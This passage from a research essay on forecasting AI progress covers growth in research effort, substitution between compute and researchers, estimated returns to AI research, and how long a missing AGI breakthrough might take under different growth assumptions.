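g_S is the growth rate of research effort, L is human researchers, E is experimental compute, and K is the compute that runs AI research assistants. Each s is an input's share of spending. Growth rates are logarithmic, so an input that triples in a year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

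The weights follow from assuming that companies spend their research money well, which means moving it between staff and computers until the last dollar spent on each brings the same gain. If computers take two-thirds of the budget, 1 percent more computing costs twice as much as 1 percent more staff, so it must also bring twice the gain. Each input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If companies misjudge what they need, the shares reflect only their beliefs about each input's value.

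Cunningham and colleagues assume in their own calculation that staff and experimental compute both triple every year, so research effort also triples, whatever each input's share. They leave out the third input because they have no data on its share, although OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

The shares matter when the inputs grow at different rates. Suppose research staff grow 1.6-fold a year, like OpenAI's total staff, and experimental compute grows 3.3-fold, like the world's chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. With that weight on labour, research effort grows 2.6-fold a year (1.6^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3)). Whitfill and colleagues use a labour weight of about two-thirds for OpenAI, taken from earlier work, which gives twofold growth.

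A forecaster with spending data can get the same answer by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of spending. Suppose a laboratory divides its budget equally between staff and computers and doubles the total in a year when wages rise by 10 percent and computing gets 30 percent cheaper. Its research inputs grow by a factor of

2 / (1.1^0.5 × 0.7^0.5) ≈ 2.3

Dividing spending by wages alone, as Bloom and colleagues did for other industries, would give 2/1.1, or about 1.8. That method understates growth in any field that spends heavily on something that is rapidly getting cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues say no existing price index fits AI research, because computing prices fall quickly and wages do not.

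### When one input cannot replace the other

If the weights never change, the spend-weighted average corresponds to what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

S = E^(1−α) L^α

Whitfill and colleagues use this form as an alternative to their main model, which counts only experimental compute. α is the weight on labour. The function implies that companies keep spending the same shares of their budgets on staff and computers however cheap computers become. It also implies that enough computing power can make up for any shortage of staff, and vice versa.

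A more general function lets the forecaster choose how easily one input replaces the other:

S = (γ E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter γ sets the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, cost-minimizing companies raise computing per employee by σ percent. The two inputs are good substitutes when σ is above 1 and poor ones when it is below 1. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0 the inputs cannot replace each other, so the scarcer one limits output, as when a laboratory has more computers than its staff can use.

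Suppose a laboratory quadruples its experimental compute and expands its staff by half every year. It starts with equal spending on compute and staff, and its initial research effort is set to 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 3 | Research effort after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.50-fold | 1.50-fold | 3.4 |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 2.18-fold | 1.63-fold | 6.4 |
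| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.45-fold | 2.45-fold | 14.7 |
| 2.58 (good substitutes) | 2.63-fold | 3.34-fold | 26.5 |

In the first year, every row except the top one gives growth of between 2.2-fold and 2.6-fold, so the spend-weighted average is a fair approximation. By the third year, the laboratory has 64 times as much compute but only 3.4 times as many people. Growth then falls toward the staff growth rate of 1.5-fold a year if compute is a poor substitute for staff, because most of the compute adds little, or rises toward the compute growth rate of fourfold a year if it is a good substitute.

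The starting mix also matters. The same laboratory's research effort grows 2.9-fold a year if the Cobb-Douglas weight on compute is two-thirds instead of one-half, and 2.1-fold if it is one-third.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research to find out whether a shortage of computing power would hold research back once AI systems could do the work of researchers. They used 27 yearly observations from four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so they could check how strongly the companies shifted toward it.

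In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, meaning that when compute became 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee. By this estimate, compute is a very good substitute for staff.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, and that each test takes more compute as those models grow. They therefore divided research compute by the compute used for training. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. On this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow values below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

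Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to correct for other influences on relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

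They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which overstates how robust the baseline version is. Calculating computing prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. The estimate from 2020 onward has a standard error of about 0.7, so it does not rule out values below 1 either.

The near-zero estimates look steadier, but that may be largely because of how Whitfill and Wu built their data. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments that a company could run constant. Research compute per employee also moves closely with training compute, which the second version includes as a control, so little variation remains for prices to explain. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that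 this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

The one-third ratio also seems inconsistent with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in the same year. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of research and training. Even if the one-third ratio is wrong, the error affects the two estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

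Both versions have other weaknesses. The staff figures include salespeople and managers, and many of the wages had to be estimated from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The baseline has better data, but adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

The choice between them can even change whether research inputs are rising or falling. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If research compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold, the number of near-frontier experiments that researchers can run falls by about 27 percent a year. They can run many more useful experiments if results from models a thousandth of the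 size carry over to large ones. But this raises the number by the same factor every year, so it still falls over time unless researchers keep getting better at learning from small models.

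## Estimates of diminishing returns in AI research

A forecaster needs to know both how fast AI research effort is growing and how much progress the extra effort brings. Researchers usually estimate the second by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles when a new method reaches that level with half the computing power.

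In a field that grows steadily, the idea production function makes technology grow at the rate λ g_S / β. Dividing by g_S gives

r = g_A / g_S = λ / β

The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency takes twice the effort if r is 1, about 1.4 times the effort if r is 2 (2^(1/2)), and four times the effort if r is 0.5 (2^(1/0.5)). Based on figures from Bloom and colleagues, r is about 5 for chip density and 0.3 for the American economy.

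Most people who have estimated r for AI wanted to know whether it is above 1, because if it is, AI systems that do their own research might keep speeding up progress without more hardware. Someone waiting for an undiscovered idea has no special reason to care about that threshold, but can use the same estimates to see how quickly AI research is getting harder.

### Why the ratio cannot separate λ from β

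*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the American economy, whereas Bloom and colleagues assumed λ = 1 and got a β of 3.1. Steady growth reveals only the ratio of the two parameters, and both pairs give an r of about 0.3. Taking logarithms of the growth rate shows what other data could separate them:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln S − β ln A

To estimate λ and β separately, a statistician needs periods in which ln S and ln A moved differently.

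In real data the two often rise almost in step. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how much information is left. A correlation of ρ between the two logarithms multiplies the effective number of data points by 1 − ρ². The correlation in the American data is 0.974, so 67 years of records provide about as much information as three data points.

Their best fit to those data has a λ of 1.3 and a β of 5.4, with standard errors of 0.8 and 2.5. They could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes that, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside these data.

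### Early evidence from benchmarks

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis was an early attempt to apply the method to AI. Clancy reports in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that Besiroglu measured effort by the number of authors publishing on a topic and progress by scores on standard tests, with 56 measures of progress for computer vision alone. The number of computer vision researchers rose about tenfold while the rate of progress stayed roughly the same. Besiroglu found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs.

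Progress per researcher therefore fell to about a tenth, but β also depends on how many times the underlying technology doubled in that period. With λ = 1, β is 0.33 if it doubled ten times and 1.7 if it doubled only twice. Test scores are a poor guide to the number of doublings because they cannot go above 100 percent. A program that improves from 98 to 99 percent accuracy gains only one percentage point but halves its errors. Later studies mostly avoid this problem by measuring how much computing a program needs to reach a fixed score.

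### The best data come from chess

Stockfish is a free chess program that its developers have improved continually since before 2013. Erdil and colleagues made 255 estimates of its efficiency, covering the period up to 2024, by converting its playing strength into the equivalent saving in computing. They measured research effort by the number of trial games and other tests that developers completed each day on the project's shared testing platform.

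The estimates for chess are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is about 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests raises the rate of progress by about 31 percent, while each doubling of efficiency lowers it by about 28 percent. Both parameters could be estimated because testing rose and fell in ways that efficiency did not. The link between testing and progress was statistically significant, with a 0.4 percent chance of a result this strong if testing had no effect.

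Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by its testing growth of 23 percent would have given an r of 2.4, nearly three times the estimate of 0.825. Division overestimates r here because it assumes that progress has settled at its steady rate. With r at 0.825, 23 percent growth in testing supports only about 19 percent growth in efficiency in the long run, so Stockfish was improving much faster than it could sustain. AI may be in a similar position if its research effort surged recently.

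Even this estimate could be wrong about cause and effect, since rapid improvement in the program may also lead developers to run more tests. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes the amount of research without affecting progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor but did not find one with enough data.

### Thin data for other software

For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the authors publishing on the subject. This is too little data to determine two parameters, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for r ran from about 0.03 to 38.

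The calculation makes the ranges much narrower, though they are still wide. In image recognition, where efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, the central estimate of r is 1.4 and the 90 percent range is 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate is 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints.

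The individual parameters remain almost unknown. In image recognition, λ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 6 and β anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1. The central estimate of λ is 1.4, which would mean doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That would be the opposite of crowding, but with so little data, the estimate probably reflects the starting assumptions more than how research works.

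Some of the inputs are also weaker than the calculations make them appear. The highest estimate, 3.5, is for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Erdil and colleagues derived the solvers' rate of improvement by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. If the true doubling time were four years, simple division would give an estimate half as large.

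### Estimates for language models

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Daniel Eth combined this evidence and put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They began with the figure for image recognition and a preliminary finding by Epoch AI that r for language models is at least as high. They also compared the 28 percent annual improvement of a typical algorithm on large problems with roughly 7 percent growth in the number of American programmers and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4.

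These figures leave out some kinds of progress, so Eth and Davidson adjusted them upward. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run might double r, and so might new capabilities that don't show up as savings in computing. Both adjustments are guesses, and the 1 to 4 range is a considered judgment rather than the output of a statistical model.

Cunningham and colleagues made a simpler estimate for language models in 2026. They took a threefold annual improvement in training efficiency and a threefold annual rise in research effort at the leading companies, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Other estimates of efficiency growth in their review would give different answers with the same growth in effort:

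| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, leading models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, central estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The measure of research effort matters even more. If efficiency triples each year while the field grows by 9 percent, as the count of AI papers suggests, r is about 13 (ln 3 / ln 1.09) instead of 1. Neither measure is clearly right. The staff and computers of a few companies leave out universities and smaller companies, which also improve language models. The count of papers covers too many subjects and omits computing power.

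A forecaster can use either value of r if the forecast measures effort the same way as the estimate of r did. An r of 13 with 9 percent annual growth in effort implies a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, as does an r of 1 with a threefold annual rise in effort. But combining the r of 13 with the threefold rise would imply a more than millionfold improvement each year.

The estimates of growth in research effort and in efficiency also have to cover the same period. The surge in spending on coding agents may now be making research effort grow much faster, but Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure, partly because their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024.

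Efficiency can also be measured by how much computing a finished model needs to run, instead of how much developers need to train it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, the computing needed fell about 3.2-fold a year. Because this figure comes from a few models over a short period, the paper averages it with three measures of training efficiency to get 2.5-fold. Staff at the leading companies grew 2.3-fold to 2.4-fold a year, so r is slightly above 1. Using the GPQA figure alone would raise r to about 1.35.

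| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 (two standard errors) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | Erdil and colleagues |
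| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| AI software overall | Several | None | 1 to 4 | Forethought |
| AI software, with hardware held fixed | Several | None | 0.5 to 2 | Forethought |
| Training language models | Staff and experimental compute | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.1, using the other efficiency estimates | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Running and training language models | Staff | 1.05 to 1.1 | Not given | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |

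Many of the central estimates are near 1, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies share data and researchers, and several rely on the simple division that gave nearly three times the better estimate for chess. Both 0.5 and 2 are plausible values of r for language models. In a steadily growing field, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes a hundredfold rise in research effort if r is 0.5, but only about a threefold rise if r is 2.

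### Growing computing power may inflate the estimates

AI researchers have had more computing power every year, so some of the progress that these studies attribute to research may be due to the added computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that this would bias the published values of r upward. Eth and Davidson shared this concern, so they lowered their range to 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stops improving. They suspected that each increase in computing scale lets researchers find new easy ideas, and that these would run out faster if computing stayed at the same scale.

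Experiments support part of this explanation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they largely replaced in language processing. The transformer needed about 1/8 as much computing as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 1/29 as much to reach a higher level. With as much computing as leading developers used in 2017, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold. By contrast, later refinements to the transformer and a better training procedure helped small and large models by about the same factor.

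Estimates of efficiency growth are lower for small models than for leading ones because small models get only part of the benefit of the transformer. Developers of the largest models get more of that benefit each time they scale up, even if nobody has found a new idea since.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas for AI capability, C, in terms of algorithms, A, and training compute, T. The usual assumption is

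C = A × T

so analysts calculate A by dividing capability by compute. Suppose the truth is instead

C = min(A, T) × T

which means that better algorithms help only if developers have enough computing power to use them. Let A be 20 and T be 10. Capability is then 100, and an analyst using the usual formula concludes that A is 10. If T doubles to 20 while the algorithms stay the same, capability rises to 400 and the analyst concludes that A has doubled to 20. The analyst credits research with a doubling that came entirely from bigger computers.

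But researchers may also have looked for ideas that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to grow. If it stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. The historical r would then be less misleading. Nobody knows how much progress this change would bring, since the leading companies have had little reason to try it.

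### Team sizes and reference lists

If AI ideas are getting harder to find, researchers may need to know more before they can contribute anything new. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. It should lead to longer reference lists, and to larger teams because each person can master only part of a field.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, looks for signs of diminishing returns in 5,186 papers from twelve long-established journals and conferences and in 1,422 prominent preprints. The papers date from 1980 to 2023. Average team size and the average number of references both rose, and rose faster among the preprints. Earlier studies had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

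A commenter replied that academic habits could explain the trends equally well, since graduate students now have to publish more papers and can do so by joining more teams. The commenter also suspected that the number of AI papers has grown faster than the number of researchers, which might suggest that ideas are getting easier to find. The post's author conceded that the original conclusion was too strong and called the evidence a weak addition to a case that rests mostly on evidence from other fields.

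The trends also can't be used to estimate β, since they measure how researchers work rather than how much they achieve. The burden of knowledge might be lighter for the missing breakthrough than for the next improvement to language models, because someone trying a different approach needs to know fewer details of the current one.

### Do the estimates apply to breakthroughs?

The main reason to apply these estimates to a single rare breakthrough is that the measured gains include past breakthroughs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the switch to transformers cut the computing needed for a given performance sevenfold. All algorithmic improvements together cut it about 20,000-fold over nine years, so on a logarithmic scale the transformer accounts for about 20 percent of the gain (ln 7 / ln 20,000), or nearly two years of ordinary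 progress. The paper also found no clear slowdown after 2017.

On those figures, the most important idea in modern AI was a large step in a fairly steady process. If researchers find large and small ideas in much the same way, a measured r should provide some information about both. In Kortum's model with λ = 1, for example, an idea that is ten times as good is about a third as common if r is 2, a tenth as common if r is 1 and a hundredth as common if r is 0.5.

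However, the sevenfold figure may be too low. Ho and colleagues point out that the transformer may also have made it easier to use more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found a 77-fold advantage at the scale of 2017. Using that figure in the same calculation would raise the transformer's share from 20 to 44 percent, or about four years of progress. One design change would then account for almost half of the progress that analysts use to estimate the return to ordinary research.

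Chess provides a more direct test. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, but jumps of that size were uncommon in its simulations. They also report that large jumps are very unlikely under the model when it is fitted only to data from before 2020, so the previous seven years of refinements had given almost no indication that one was coming.

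The count of chess tests also left out most of the effort behind that jump, because researchers had been developing neural networks outside chess for decades. Bloom and colleagues had the same difficulty with the price of light, which they wanted to include in their study. Light became cheaper because of electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not work out which research to count. Studies of research productivity may therefore tend to leave out cases in which a new kind of technology replaced an old one.

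Efficiency is also hard to define for a breakthrough that makes something possible for the first time, because an analyst can compare the computing that two methods need only if both can do the task. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. An idea that let AI systems learn a new job from a few days' experience might not reduce that time at all. So finding the missing breakthrough might not change the data series that forecasters use to estimate r, at least at first.

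Benchmarks may have steered researchers away from such ideas. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace AI's concentration on ever-larger deep learning models to the field's adoption of benchmarks as its measure of success. They credit this approach with remarkable achievements but argue that it has kept researchers from overcoming some long-standing limitations. Some estimates also rest on narrower evidence. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2023), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated their idea production function for AI from two computer-vision tasks. If researchers mostly work on what benchmarks measure, a high r shows that they are good at improving present methods, but it may be a poor guide to their chance of replacing those methods.

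A new method could also restore higher returns to research, as a new category of product might. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues studied topics within a scientific discipline and found that newer ones continually displace older ones while total activity grows without a loss of quality. But this finding concerns progress after a breakthrough and doesn't show how much effort the breakthrough itself will take.

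Counting breakthroughs instead of refinements would avoid some of these problems, but there are too few breakthroughs to estimate their rate precisely. If the transformer is the only one in the nine years that Ho and colleagues studied, and breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate, the 90 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from one every two years to one every 175 years. The range would be even wider if researchers disagreed about which ideas count as breakthroughs.

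Knowing r doesn't help narrow that range either. Efficiency doubled about 14 times in those nine years, and research effort also doubled about 14 times if it grew threefold a year. A forecaster would therefore estimate one breakthrough for every 14 doublings of effort, whether or not they measured efficiency.

The estimates are more useful under the threshold assumption, in which AI methods only have to reach some higher level of efficiency. In a steadily growing field, a thousandfold gain (about ten doublings) takes a 32-fold rise in research effort if r is 2, a thousandfold rise if r is 1 and a millionfold rise if r is 0.5.

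## How growth in effort changes the expected wait

In Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander grants that AGI needs a "new paradigm" but argues that it could still be close. He is answering people who say that AGI must be far away because language models can never become AGI. He estimates the wait for the missing breakthrough in years, using little more than the dates of earlier breakthroughs.

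### Nine years since the transformer

Alexander first asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. The human brain is a neural network and has general intelligence, so he expects AGI to use neural networks too, and probably deep learning. He adds that LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models or the transformer. The missing idea would then be about as big as the transformer (2017), or at most as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

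Alexander then applies Lindy's law. Under this law, a wait that has lasted nine years has an even chance of lasting at least nine more. It has a 25 percent chance of ending within three, because the total exceeds twelve years with probability 9/12. For an idea as big as deep learning, the wait has an even chance of ending within 16 years and a 25 percent chance of ending within about five. Alexander notes that people who expect AGI from language models alone also think it will take roughly three to five years. In a companion post on Astral Codex Ten, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he defends the law as the right default for anyone who does not understand the process behind a trend.

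The median wait depends on the landmark chosen as the starting point. Alexander's list also includes the 2024 advance in which models learned to reason at length before answering, and counting from then gives a median of two years. Counting from the multi-layer network of 1967 gives 59 years.

Lindy's law also doesn't use the earlier gaps between landmarks. It corresponds to a = 1 in the gamma formula, and each success the forecaster has seen adds one to a. If the transformer counts as one success in the 16 years since 2010, the chance of no discovery in the next t years is (16/(16+t))², and the median wait is 6.6 years. If deep learning and the transformer count as two successes in the 59 years since 1967, the median wait is about 15 years. Alexander's figure of nine years is between these two.

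The wait for an equally important idea may also have been shorter than nine years, because somebody may have published one in 2024 without anyone noticing.

Alexander calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on the wait because he expects growth in AI research, including research by AI systems, to more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. He gives no calculation. Whether he is right depends on how progress relates to the chance of a discovery and on whether the growth continues.

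### What steady growth does to the median

The waits below are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts. They assume that research effort in the field has always grown at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, so each year's effort is 22 percent larger than the last. This growth is faster than that of AI papers and much slower than that of AI computing power. The calculations also assume no crowding (λ = 1) unless otherwise noted, and they count all research since 2017 as part of the search.

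Under the equal-percentage assumption, every 1 percent gain in the level of technology, A, is equally likely to yield the discovery. Cumulative effort grows by 20 percent a year, so ln A rises by 0.2/β a year and has risen by 1.8/β since 2017. By Lindy's law, there is an even chance that the discovery needs a further rise of at least 1.8/β, which would take nine years at the same pace. Both β and the growth rate cancel out, so the median wait would be the same whether cumulative effort grew by 5 percent a year or by 50 percent.

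Fast growth therefore does not by itself make the wait shorter than Lindy's law predicts, because the field was growing just as fast during the nine years in which nobody found the idea. The wait shortens only if growth speeds up. If ln A began to rise twice as fast tomorrow, the median wait would fall to 4.5 years.

Doubling the growth rate of effort from 20 to 40 percent would not do this immediately, because cumulative effort includes all the earlier work. Take today's effort as one unit a year. The total so far is then 1/0.2, or 5 units, and after t years of faster growth it is

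R = 2.5 + 2.5 e^(0.4t)

It has to reach 5e^1.8, or about 30 units, which takes 6.0 years.

Alexander's remark that growing numbers of researchers offset harder ideas matches this case exactly. His expectation that AI will do better than Lindy's law depends on a future acceleration in research. AI systems that do research could provide one, but an acceleration that began in 2022, for example, has already increased the number of failed attempts as well as the pace of research.

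The equal-step assumption, under which every unit added to A is equally likely to yield the discovery, is more favourable. Write x for the growth rate of A, which is 0.2/β, and set A to 1 today. In 2017 it was e^(−9x), so it has gained 1 − e^(−9x) since then. The median wait is the time it takes to gain the same amount again:

e^(xt) − 1 = 1 − e^(−9x)

t = ln(2 − e^(−9x)) / x

The median wait is 3.0 years if β = 1, 4.7 years if β = 2 and 6.6 years if β = 5. As β rises further, the median approaches nine years because A grows so slowly that each year adds about as many units as the one before.

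The figure for β = 1 applies at any β if each researcher-year has the same chance of success, as in Kortum's model of random search. Since 2017, researchers have done about 83 percent of all the work ever done in this field, and at today's growth rate they will do the same amount again in three years.

The choice of landmark hardly matters when the wait is measured this way. The median wait for an idea as big as deep learning is 3.4 years instead of 3.0, whereas Alexander's calendar count gives 16 and nine years. The median cannot exceed the time cumulative effort takes to double, about 3.5 years here, however long ago the search began.

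Long waits also become much less likely. The calendar version of Lindy's law gives a 10 percent chance that the discovery takes more than 81 years. If instead each researcher-year has the same chance of success, and research effort keeps growing until it is more than eight times as large as today, there is a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 11 years.

If each unit of research has the same chance of producing the breakthrough, the expected wait also depends heavily on how research effort is measured. The table compares four measures. To test each one on the recent past, the last column shows the probability that a forecaster using the same method in 2021 would have given to no breakthrough by 2026.

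| Measure of the search | Growth per year | Median wait from 2026 | No breakthrough by 2026, as forecast in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | None | 9 years | 44% |
| Research growing like AI papers | 9% | 5.0 years | 35% |
| Illustrative field | 22% | 3.0 years | 24% |
| Research growing like staff and computing at leading companies | 200% | 8 months | 0.4% |

The last row is hard to believe. Its median wait would also have been about eight months in 2021 and in every year since. If it is right, either there has been a very unlikely run of failures, or the advances of 2022 and 2024 were breakthroughs of the right size. A simpler explanation is that tripling the staff and computers does not triple the chance of finding a new idea. The other three rows fit what happened, so this test can't be used to choose among them.

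### A target at a known distance

No probabilities are necessary if the forecaster knows how much better AI methods have to become. Suppose the discovery comes when A reaches ten times its present level. A grows at the rate λ × 0.2/β, so the wait is

t = β ln 10 / (0.2 λ)

With λ = 1, the wait is 11.5 years if β = 1 and 23 years if β = 2. Crowding doubles these waits to 23 and 46 years at λ = 0.5. Raising the target from tenfold to thousandfold would triple all four waits.

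The expected wait does not depend on β or λ if the forecaster measures the remaining distance in years of past progress and research effort keeps growing at its old rate. For example, if AI methods still have to improve by as much as they did in the past decade, this takes another decade. A high β makes further progress harder, but it also means that the past decade's progress was small.

A forecaster who starts from a target such as "ten times as efficient" can use the same shortcut. By the central estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used, the efficiency of training language models triples every year, so the last tenfold gain took 2.1 years and the next will take as long at the same pace. The wait for β = 1 in the illustrative field is longer, at 11.5 years, because that field improves by only 22 percent a year. With 20 percent growth in effort, efficiency would triple every year only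 if β were about 0.18. The estimates of β near 1 for language models use a measure of effort that triples every year, so combining them with 20 percent growth would make the estimated wait more than five times too long.

### When growth speeds up or stops

The shortcut fails when the growth rate of effort changes. Take the tenfold target with β = 1, and suppose effort stays at today's level of one unit a year. Cumulative effort is 5 units and has to reach 50, which takes 45 years instead of 11.5. If effort grows for another four years and then levels off, cumulative effort reaches 11.1 units and yearly effort 2.2 units by the end of those four years. The remaining 38.9 units take another 17.5 years, for a total of 21.5.

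The same method gives the other waits in the table. Those in the first four rows are medians from Lindy's law, counting from 2017.

| What brings the discovery | Growth doubles to 40% | Growth stays at 20% | Effort levels off after four years | Effort levels off now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance per researcher-year, any β | 2.5 years | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Equal chance per unit of A, β = 2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
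| Equal chance per unit of A, β = 5 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 14 |
| Equal chance per 1% gain in A, any β | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 25 |
| Tenfold gain in A, β = 0.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 11 |
| Tenfold gain in A, β = 1 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 21.5 | 45 |
| Tenfold gain in A, β = 2 | 13 | 23 | 224 | 495 |

Doubling the growth rate of effort shortens the waits by 19 to 43 percent. Ending growth can lengthen them by far more, especially when they were already long. It adds about a year to the shortest median wait and makes the longest wait more than twenty times as long.

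Lindy's law therefore gives an upper bound on the median wait only while effort keeps growing. If effort levelled off now and percentage gains were what mattered, the median wait would be 25 years, nearly three times Alexander's figure.

If effort stops growing, the expected wait also depends on which values of β and λ are right, even among values that past data cannot tell apart. Under steady growth, a tenfold gain takes 23 years with either λ = 0.5 and β = 1 or λ = 1 and β = 2. If effort levels off now, it takes 90 years with the first pair and 495 with the second. The second wait is longer because ideas keep getting harder to find after the field stops growing, whereas crowding stops getting worse.

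### Why growth could slow around 2030

Effort cannot keep growing forever at the recent pace of the leading companies, and several limits may take hold around 2030. Forecasters who examined these limits in early 2025 expected a single training run to cost about $10 billion by 2028, which the largest technology companies could pay for from profits. Another tenfold increase would require investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computers, and the one after that, trillions.

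The supply of electricity and chips physically limits growth in effort. At the rate of sales in early 2025, AI chips would use more than 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need over 40 percent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. It could make about five times as many by switching factory capacity from mobile phone chips, but making fifty times as many would require a huge building programme.

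The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and the whole field cannot grow that fast for long. Research would continue under all these limits, but its growth rate would fall, probably over several years, unless AI systems could by then do enough of the research to replace the missing people.

The effect on progress could still be large. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50 percent a year instead of tripling, a gain that used to take two and a half years, roughly the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4, would take 6.8 years.

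The financial limit has already moved, as large companies have proved able to afford hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). But four of the five spent more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, so further growth depends increasingly on what lenders and shareholders will provide.

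### Computing power and the length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues used the same idea production function to work out how a slowdown in computing would affect AI capabilities. They measured capability by the time horizon, which is the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. According to METR, an organization that tests AI systems, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

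In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency in turn grows through experiments, which also need computing power. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g_C, then the time horizon grows at the rate
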